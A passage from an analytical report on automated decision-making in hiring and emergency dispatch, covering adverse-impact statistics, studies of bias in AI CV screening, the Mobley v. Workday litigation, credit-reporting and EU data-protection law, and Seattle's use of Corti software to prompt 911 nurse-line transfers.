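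z = (difference between the two pass rates) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the pass rate for all applicants, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. The retailer's z is about 3.3. If it had only 100 applicants and passed 5 of 40 from group A and 12 of 60 from group B, the ratio would be much the same at 0.63, but z would be about 1 and the gap could well be due to chance. A small employer can therefore have a low ratio for years without anyone being able to show that the software caused it.

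A low ratio can start an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law. Investigators have to consider whether the screening serves a business need and whether a less discriminatory method would serve it as well. Disparate-impact liability has also lost political support, since a 2025 Trump administration executive order put it under scrutiny.

The result depends heavily on which applications are counted together. Across all of pymetrics's 4.2 million applications, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which does not indicate adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately, because American guidelines apply the standard job by job. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions, which received about a quarter of all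 applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent of positions, which received 14.7 per cent of applications from Asian applicants. They argue against pooling because software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate. The official example for New York City's compulsory bias audits appears to pool the data in this way.

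Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and its games contained no names or other obvious signs of race. The data end in 2022 and cover one vendor, so they cannot show how common the problem is today. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, lists an audit that found the same pattern in about 497,000 records from a public employment pipeline, where overall parity hid disparities by salary and age.

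### What the recruiter cannot see

The recruiter can see none of this on her screen. Group A made up 40 per cent of the applicants but only 29 per cent of her files (48 of 168). The software shows her only the applicants who passed, so she would not notice the difference unless she also knew who had applied.

Treating the 168 fairly does not help either. If she invites half of each group, she invites 24 people from group A and 60 from group B, which is 6 and 10 per cent of those who applied, so the ratio is still 0.6. She could close the gap only by inviting people from group A at five-thirds of the rate for group B, and choosing by group would itself be discrimination. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for oversight, she lacks both the knowledge and the power to correct the software's rejections, however careful she is.

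The employer could give her some of both by mixing rejected files, unmarked, into her queue. If she would have invited 5 out of 50 of these applicants, roughly 83 of the 832 rejected applicants were probably worth a look. The woman whose CV has a side column would also have a small chance of somebody opening it.

Even the employer may not be able to calculate a ratio, because applicants' race is often not recorded. Only 40 per cent of pymetrics's applicants had stated their race, and employers decided whether the vendor could ask. Some patterns show up only across employers. Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so a person rejected by one company would get the same score at another that used the same model. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation, a higher share than if the decisions had been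 independent. When the researchers analysed an earlier field experiment, in which fictitious applicants had applied to 108 large American companies, the share rejected by every company they applied to matched what chance predicts.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so some of those rejected everywhere may not have suited any of the jobs. Still, when they simulated applying much more widely, every sampled applicant was recommended by at least 52 of 495 models. Only the vendor had the data needed to discover this. One issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, is whether a vendor must also answer for rejections.

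### Bias in language models that screen CVs

Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to assess CVs. A 2024 study tested three such models, which ranked CVs by how closely the text resembled the job description. Names associated with white people came out ahead 85 per cent of the time and names associated with women only 11 per cent, according to the University of Washington. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that Black men fared worst.

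*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Models had to answer yes or no to inviting each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among large American employers in a 2022 field experiment. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8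 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers adjust models after initial training. They consider bias in either direction unfair.

The four-fifths rule compares groups by the ratio of their pass rates, so the same gap in percentage points can breach it or comply with it. If the software passes 12 per cent of one group and 9 per cent of the other, the ratio is 0.75, which is a breach. At 60 and 57 per cent, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.95, which complies. An employer that accepts few applicants therefore needs a much less biased model to comply than one that accepts most of them.

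The wording of a job posting can also affect applicants' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this on six models that anyone can download. Wording that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered female candidates' scores, while wording that stressed cooperation partly restored them. Phrases that hinted at excluding some people lowered non-white candidates' scores by a large margin. These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues, but their prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date, so they did not test the effect of wording. The models in the wording study were also given a label stating the candidate's demographic group, and this label was the main cause of the effect. Few CVs include one, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary screening.

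Language models also seem to favour text written by language models. *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a working paper in which researchers simulated hiring for 24 jobs. Candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model the recruiter used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than those whose CVs a person had written. Discrimination law does not protect people who write their own CVs, so an audit by race and gender would miss this bias.

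### People choosing beside a biased recommendation

Employers often respond to such findings by saying that a recruiter makes the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this provides. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people they had recruited online in the United States, who were not professional recruiters. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

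Participants made the first choice without help. For the next three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance. Some recommendations favoured neither group, some had a moderate bias copied from real models or the reverse of that bias, and some included only one group. Participants had to pick three people, so those who chose only qualified candidates always picked two from one group and one from the other. The results for the eight well-paid occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were as follows.

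| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated share of choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate biases in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme ones only slightly. For the eight low-paid occupations, they followed one-sided recommendations about 85 per cent of the time.

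Two things appeared to reduce the effect, but neither did so reliably. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measured how readily they linked racial groups with high status. Choices that went against the usual stereotypes then became about 13 per cent more likely, but the comparisons between individual groups were not statistically significant. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them barely changed their choices when the software favoured white men for well-paid jobs, but their choices shifted by 49 per cent on average when it favoured non-white men for those jobs. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

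The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Since the candidates were equally good, nothing in the CVs contradicted the software, and using its advice to break a tie was reasonable. A participant who saw four sets of candidates also had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment does show that a conscientious reviewer can accept biased recommendations because each choice looks defensible on its own. Unlike the retailer's recruiter, the participants could read the CVs of the people the software had passed over.

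The law firm Addleshaw Goddard caught its software misjudging applicants, according to The Irish Times. It received 178 applications for an IT job, and staff reduced them to about a dozen. They then listed the best candidates and had an AI agent do the same. The lists did not match. The agent had given high scores to some glossy applications that claimed exceptional achievements after very little experience. Staff could see this because they had assessed the candidates themselves, which few employers have time to do for every vacancy.

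### Where automated hiring did better

The 1.6-point gap in the field experiment indicates that human recruiters are a poor standard of fairness, and some research finds that software improves on them. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a machine-learning screener chose better candidates than human reviewers did and interviewed more people with unconventional backgrounds. It also cites a study in which managers who overrode the result of a job test hired people who stayed for less time than the test's choices would have.

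In the largest trial, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that had received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, they randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Of those interviewed by the AI agent, 9.73 per cent received a job offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17 per cent more likely to stay in the job for at least a month. Their rate of reported gender discrimination was 3.30 per cent, compared with 5.98 per cent for human interviews. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

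In this trial the software asked the questions, while human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision. The trial therefore supports using AI to gather information about applicants but provides little evidence about letting it reject them. One of the researchers took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

Aka and colleagues tested a similar idea with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters saw a report on the interview or only the CV and a keyword score. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. The managers passed 46 per cent of those chosen with the report and 29 per cent of those chosen without it. A second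 experiment with 34,493 applications found a similar difference, but with a margin of error that included no effect. The report helped partly by checking claims, since about a fifth of the candidates who completed the interview listed a required skill they could not demonstrate.

The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of the people invited never finished it. Nobody rejected them, so they do not appear in lists of rejections. In another experiment that Aka and colleagues describe, a compulsory AI-assessed interview cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53 per cent, and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

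Such losses can hide a disparity if an employer applies the four-fifths rule only to people who finish the interview. Suppose an employer invites 500 male and 500 female applicants, 300 men and 200 women finish, and the software passes 30 per cent of each group that finished. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is then 1. Among all applicants, however, 18 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women passed, and the ratio is 0.67.

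## Whether the employer or the software vendor answers for a rejection

The applicant whose nine years of experience were recorded as four in the retailer's database has only an email that gives no reason for her rejection. Suppose she is 52 and belongs to group A, which the software passed at three-fifths the rate of group B. To make anyone explain or undo the rejection, she first needs a law that covers them, and then evidence. The retailer chose the software, but the vendor wrote the rules that misread her CV. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, is the leading American test of whether such a vendor must answer to applicants.

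### Who the law covers and what an applicant must prove

Three federal statutes matter most. Title VII covers race and sex, among other traits. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers disability. All three prohibit discrimination by an "employer" or an "employment agency". They cover only employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 under the age law. An employment agency is a business that regularly procures workers for employers. The statutes don't mention companies that sell software for sorting applicants, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

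Before suing, an applicant must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. She usually has 180 or 300 days from the rejection, depending on the state. If she claims disparate impact, she must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity affecting a protected group. She does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job.

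The employer has the pass rates and the vendor has the model, so the applicant starts with almost none of this information. She may not know that software scored her. Experts think this may explain why applicants have brought so few cases, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Meanwhile, her time to file a charge can run out.

### Mobley's complaint

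Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, a finance degree, and work experience in finance, IT support and customer service. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and sued Workday in 2023. Many employers use Workday's platform to collect and screen applications. Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Mobley said that he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tool and that all of them had rejected him.

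In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed an applicant's complaint against Workday but let him amend it. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reported that she found his own experience insufficient to show a broad disparity. It was also unclear whether he was challenging Workday's use of the tools or its customers' use of them. Almost any applicant who sues alone would face both problems.

Mobley's second complaint was more specific, alleging more than 100 rejections since 2017 for jobs whose requirements he said he met. One was at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He said people with depression were likely to do worse on the personality tests some employers had required. He also alleged that Workday's tools drew on pymetrics, the vendor whose game-based models Bommasani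 and colleagues studied.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that none of the three statutes covered it. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in July 2024. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Appeals courts elsewhere had already applied this rule to outside companies. In one case, an administrator of retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. Lin reasoned that the administrator should not have been able to escape liability by instead selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

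A vendor is an agent only if it takes part in the decision. Two months before her ruling, in a *Notice of Questions* (2024), Lin asked both sides whether Workday's tools took part or only automated criteria that employers had set in advance. In the ruling, she gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product has no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and the rejections he received in the middle of the night made that plausible.

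Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it without telling employers. The lawyer agreed that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what the tool did. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case unless vendors could be liable as agents, and that Congress had included agents in the law to close this gap.

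The gap in her example is narrower than it seems, because the graduates could still sue the employers for disparate impact, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. That claim would not allow compensatory or punitive damages, which Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. He could in principle have brought his remaining federal claims against each employer. The agent theory helps him mainly because he can sue the one company whose software they all used, instead of suing more than 100 employers.

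Mobley had also argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected this because an agency finds workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself and used Workday's software only when he applied.

### From one applicant to a group

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, and the result must not have been a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

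Workday objected that it did not recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant with a low score could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend. She left the two sides to work out whether a "good" or "fair" score would count too.

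Workday also argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications to sue together. Lin replied that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant could ask the court to stop the practice without showing that she would have got the job. Her qualifications could still matter if she sought damages. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason to withhold the notice.

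Workday later argued that the age law does not protect job applicants. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive. But two federal appeals courts, whose territories include Illinois and Florida, have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under that law. The largest group in the case therefore relies on a right that applicants in some other states do not have.

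By then the case had new plaintiffs and new claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Many of the plaintiffs lived outside California and had applied for jobs elsewhere. In June 2026 Lin let these claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability. Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. An applicant suing under California law may therefore not need to prove a case against the employer first.

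The June ruling also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that hiring algorithms can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave, even if nobody enters a diagnosis. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, both of which the plaintiffs had added without her permission.

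No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Heather Bussing, who writes about employment law, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The June ruling did not approve a class action, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that it had. The plaintiffs did not ask for approval until September 2026, when they argued that the expense and complexity of the case made individual lawsuits unrealistic, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026). Lin is due to hear the request in March 2027.

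### Workday's defence

Workday says that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools do not make hiring decisions and consider qualifications, not protected traits. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The proposed classes cover applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The case now concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match, one that rates how well an application fits a job, and one that finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday says that two different companies built these features, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to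 configure them. It also says that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match.

The variation between customers is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. If each employer's settings determined the results, a single trial could not show what happened to all the applicants. Combining the data may not help, because a combined figure can hide disparities in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

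The argument about control is weaker. A customer can switch a feature off or ignore its scores, but may not know how the software produces them. A low score can also amount to a rejection if nobody has time to open the applicant's file. The court has not yet reached the factual question of how often this happened with Workday's customers.

The plaintiffs have also failed to get some of the evidence that might answer the question. Workday says that it rigorously tests its products for bias. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order the company to hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A vendor can thus advertise its testing but withhold the results from the applicants it was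 meant to protect, at least if its lawyers ran the process. The plaintiffs have to compile their own statistics from application records, which Workday stores but normally cannot open under its contracts without a court order.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

Unlike a rejected applicant, the EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records before any lawsuit begins. In 2024 it supported Mobley's argument that a vendor can be an employer's agent. It relied on its own guidance about assessing adverse impact in hiring software, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. An internal EEOC memo that became public in September 2025 told staff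 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still use it, as lawyers at Duane Morris note in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* when discussing the Workday case. But one applicant's experience rarely reveals bias in hiring software, so losing a public investigator matters more here than it would for an insult at an interview. Some states and cities have their own rules on hiring tools, but elsewhere much now depends on whether private lawyers find a case worth the cost.

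### The Eightfold suit and credit-reporting law

In January 2026 two other job seekers sued Eightfold, a company that sells AI recruitment software, in a California state court under a law that does not require them to prove discrimination. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications, rates each person's likely success in a job from 0 to 5, and gives employers the ratings without telling the applicants. Eightfold denies wrongdoing and says it uses data that candidates share or that its customers provide.

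The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. Congress passed the federal act because companies were compiling files that could keep people from getting a loan or a job, and the files often contained mistakes those people never saw. An employer that buys a report of this kind must tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. The company that produced the report must take reasonable steps to make it accurate, and must investigate if she disputes something in it. If a company wilfully breaks these rules, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss.

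Whether this law covers hiring scores depends on its definition of a "consumer report". The definition includes information about a person's character or personal characteristics that a company assembles or evaluates for others to use in deciding whom to employ. A rating based on data from many sources seems to fit. A vendor that only processes the CV an applicant sent to one employer can argue that it supplies the employer with a tool and does not report on the applicant to anyone.

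### The SCHUFA ruling in the European Union

European law gives applicants a right that does not depend on group statistics. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The regulation's preamble cites online recruitment without human intervention as an example. For years companies could argue that a score was only a preparatory step and that the decision came later, when someone used the score.

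After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its business partners made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would not have the information needed to explain the score, and the company that had it would not have to explain it. Judge Lin made a similar argument seven months later about a different law.

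Companies may still make such decisions if a law authorises them, if the person explicitly consents, or if they are necessary for a contract. When a decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can insist that a human review it, and can contest it. In February 2025 the same court added that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

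SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, but a recruitment vendor often handles data on an employer's instructions. In that case, the regulation places most duties on the employer, even if only the vendor can explain the score. The ruling therefore applies most clearly to a vendor that decides for itself what data to use and why.

### One rejection under each law

For the warehouse applicant, the possible claims are as follows. The last assumes that she applied for a job in Germany.

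| Whom she can sue | For what | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer, under US discrimination law | A screening step that passed her group at a much lower rate | Pass rates by group at each step |
| The vendor, as the retailer's agent | The same disparity | The same rates, and proof that the vendor's software took part in the decision |
| The vendor or the retailer, under US credit-reporting law | An inaccurate report, or a rejection before she could see it | Proof that the score is a consumer report, and a copy of it |
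| The retailer, and perhaps the vendor, under EU data protection law | An automated decision without an explanation or human review | Proof that the outcome depended heavily on the score |

For the first two claims, she has to find the step that caused the disparity. Suppose the knock-out questions let through 300 of the 400 applicants in group A and 480 of the 600 in group B, or 75 and 80 per cent. The score then let through 48 of the 300 and 120 of the 480, or 16 and 25 per cent. Group A's pass rate was 0.94 times group B's on the questions and 0.64 times on the score, so she should challenge the score. If the questions had caused the disparity, the vendor would have been like the maker of the spreadsheet, and only the retailer could have been liable. But she has none of these figures when she files her claim, and one rejection does not support the inference that Lin drew from Mobley's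 hundred rejections.

Even a successful discrimination claim would not address the missing column in her CV. If the parser misreads columns equally often for both groups, the mistake is not discrimination, although it may be why she didn't get an interview. Credit-reporting law deals with this kind of error. If it applied, she would receive a report before the retailer rejected her, see the four missing years and be able to have the vendor correct them. The score removed 612 people, so a wilful failure to send those reports could cost between $61,200 and $612,000 in total. A lawyer might be more interested in a case of that size than in her claim alone.

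In Germany she could ask the retailer for its data on her and an explanation of the result. Her rejection would count as automated even without the SCHUFA ruling, because no recruiter opened her file. The ruling would help her if a recruiter had opened all 1,000 files and routinely followed the score. She could then insist that someone read the CV itself, including the side column, though the retailer would not have to give her the job.

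## How AI prompts steer emergency calls

Someone who calls for an ambulance and ends up talking to a nurse may not realise that anyone made a decision, or that software influenced it, whereas a job applicant who is screened out usually at least receives a rejection. The case with the fullest public record is in Seattle, where software from the Danish company Corti monitors medical calls to 911, the American emergency number. Much of that record comes from the Seattle Times, beginning with *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

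### One call in Seattle

Suppose a 68-year-old man calls 911 because he fell on the stairs yesterday and can hardly stand on his left leg. A Fire Department dispatcher asks him a set series of questions while Corti's software analyses the conversation. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, says the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. If it classes the call as suitable for the city's nurse line, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer.

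The dispatcher can ignore the message and send an ambulance. If she accepts it, the man speaks to a nurse at a call centre in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), which also provides most of Seattle's ambulances for less serious cases, runs the centre. The nurse can give him advice, connect him to a doctor online, send an Uber to take him to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

That ambulance also comes from AMR, but under looser rules than one sent by the dispatcher. AMR must generally meet the city's arrival-time standards or pay penalties. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the Fire Department changed the contract in 2022, when the nurse line opened, to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from both the standards and tracking. The man could wait for hours without AMR breaking its contract, and the city would have no record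 of the wait.

If the man's hip turned out to be broken, everyone involved would have a plausible defence. Corti's software only made a suggestion, the dispatcher followed the department's protocol, the nurse could not examine him, and AMR kept to its contract. The man would not know about the prompt, because nobody tells callers that software is analysing their calls.

### Pamela Hogan's wait

The contract affected emergency calls before the prompts existed. On 8 April 2022, Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 with knee pain, and the dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, as the contract allowed, although she called 911 back several times. Her estate says she died without receiving care. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* describes the wait as one for a callback and adds that her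 body was found at home weeks later.

The estate sued the city and AMR, although public agencies often have some immunity from such claims. AMR settled in the summer of 2026. A settlement can compensate a family, but it does not establish whether the nurse or the company acted wrongly, or whether an ambulance would have saved her.

Corti's live prompts played no part in this, because the department started using them in December 2023, 20 months after Hogan's call. The department already managed its question scripts on Corti's platform, as the company announced through Business Wire in 2021. But according to the department, the AI analysed only completed calls at that time, to check their quality.

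Some accounts have nevertheless linked the death to the software. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a wrongful-death lawsuit among the system's consequences. If the public makes the same mistake and blames the software for Hogan's wait, the people who removed the time limit from the contract are less likely to be held accountable.

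At a council committee hearing in September 2026, Councilmember Bob Kettle pointed out that the city cannot know whether Hogan's experience was unusual, because it does not track such waits. Scoggins replied that tracking them was up to AMR, and that these calls "are now out of our system". Some other cities with nurse lines track these ambulances and set time limits for them. Seattle could try to do the same, but AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract expires. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked AMR for a change.

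### What a 32 per cent rise shows

The prompts make the gap in the contract more important because it now affects more calls. In a 2024 Corti press release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the company's technology and "real-time prompting" with raising referrals to nurse lines by more than 50 per cent. In May 2026, after questions from the Seattle Times, the department corrected the figure to 32 per cent. No outside body has verified either number.

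The department introduced the prompts because some dispatchers used the nurse line more than others, and it wanted them to identify suitable calls more consistently. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. Transfers can increase without becoming more consistent. Suppose two dispatchers each take 1,000 similar calls, and after the prompts are introduced, one goes from 100 transfers to 132 and the other from 200 to 264. Transfers have risen by 32 per cent, but a caller is still twice as likely to reach a nurse if the second dispatcher answers.

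The increase may still have been good for patients, since dispatchers may have been sending ambulances to many people who needed only advice. To find out, someone would have to check how many of the additional callers needed an ambulance after all, and how long it took to come. The department told the Seattle Times in May that it had no figures on whether the AI was improving outcomes, and the contract leaves the waiting times with AMR.

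The Next Web's inference that dispatchers follow the prompts more often than not does not follow from the 32 per cent figure. In the example, the two dispatchers together transferred 96 more callers, which they could have done by accepting 96 of 100 prompts or 96 of 1,000. Only the first would suggest that they rarely disagree with the software, so an investigator needs to know how many prompts it gave.

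CONFIRE, a dispatch agency in California, also collects this kind of information. Its dispatch software prompts staff whenever a call meets the criteria for its nurse line, and the agency publicly reports why staff did not transfer eligible calls. It also separates calls that meet the criteria from those its policy allows staff to transfer. The policy excludes calls outside the nurse line's hours and some situations, such as a child without an adult. The software bases its prompts on the code that staff give the call, so they are simpler than Corti's. But managers at CONFIRE can see whether staff refuse transfers for good reasons, which they could not tell from a rise in transfers alone.

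Seattle's prompts also steer dispatchers only toward the nurse line. The department says it uses AI on live calls only in connection with that line, so the software can point out a call that the dispatcher might have transferred, but it does not warn her that a caller she is about to transfer needs an ambulance. Dispatchers may learn to treat the absence of a prompt as a reason for caution, but nobody has reported whether they do. A system that corrects only missed transfers will tend to produce more mistaken ones, even if each suggestion looks reasonable.

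### The case for the prompts

The department and Corti reply that people still make the decisions. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told the Seattle Times that the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" on each call and that the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. Corti says that it supports trained dispatchers who follow the department's protocols, and that the rise in transfers was in line with those protocols. Seattle dispatchers are therefore in a better position than the call-taker in the stroke example, who had to justify each refusal in writing. They also hear the caller themselves, so they may know something the software has missed.

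Sending callers with minor complaints to the nurse line also keeps ambulances available for emergencies such as heart attacks. "We only have so many units to go out the door," Scoggins told the council committee. AI can also check whether dispatchers asked the right questions on far more completed calls than the department's staff could review. Corti says that it does not own the Seattle data and is not allowed to use it to train its software for other customers. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was not clear whether the system was good or bad, and that the public needed to know much more.

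But the department cannot justify every outcome by pointing to the dispatcher's authority. Its medical director publicly credited the prompts with a large rise in transfers to nurses. If the prompts caused the rise, some callers went to a nurse who would otherwise have received an ambulance, and the department should be able to explain why that was right for them. The Austrian employment service that Green describes also claimed credit for its software and then pointed to its staff's authority over decisions.

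The dispatcher's freedom to refuse a prompt also doesn't change the decisions that others made before the call, including which calls trigger a prompt and AMR's exemption from the time limits. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the department's approach at the hearing because it keeps humans "in the loop". A dispatcher can catch some wrong suggestions, but she cannot hurry an ambulance that a nurse in Texas orders an hour later.

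### The review that did not happen

Since 2017, Seattle law has required city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The Fire Department never submitted Corti's software for approval. According to The Next Web, the department's position is that the software is not a surveillance technology because it does not store call audio or identify callers. No court has ruled on this interpretation.

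The interpretation looks weak. The law covers technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, and software can analyse a caller without keeping a recording. Corti has also used residents' calls to train its system for the department, and their 2019 agreement described access to real calls as critical to this training. The city had already treated another of the department's dispatch systems as surveillance technology. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined that system for the city auditor. It recommends which vehicles to send, based on the caller's location and reported problem, and the dispatcher decides. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, said of Corti that he did not know "how you escape a surveillance review".

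Corti advertised its work in Seattle in press releases, and an Urbanist article on the city's AI pilots mentioned a Fire Department test of Corti that included audio analysis of non-emergency calls. This publicity is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because a press release is aimed at possible customers and nobody has to answer questions about it. Corti's chief executive has also written that AI has given Seattle's dispatchers real-time support since 2019, whereas the department says live use began much later. The contracts might help settle this, but officials could not describe their current contracts with Corti when the Seattle Times asked. They put the annual cost at about $260,000 but could not give a detailed account of it.

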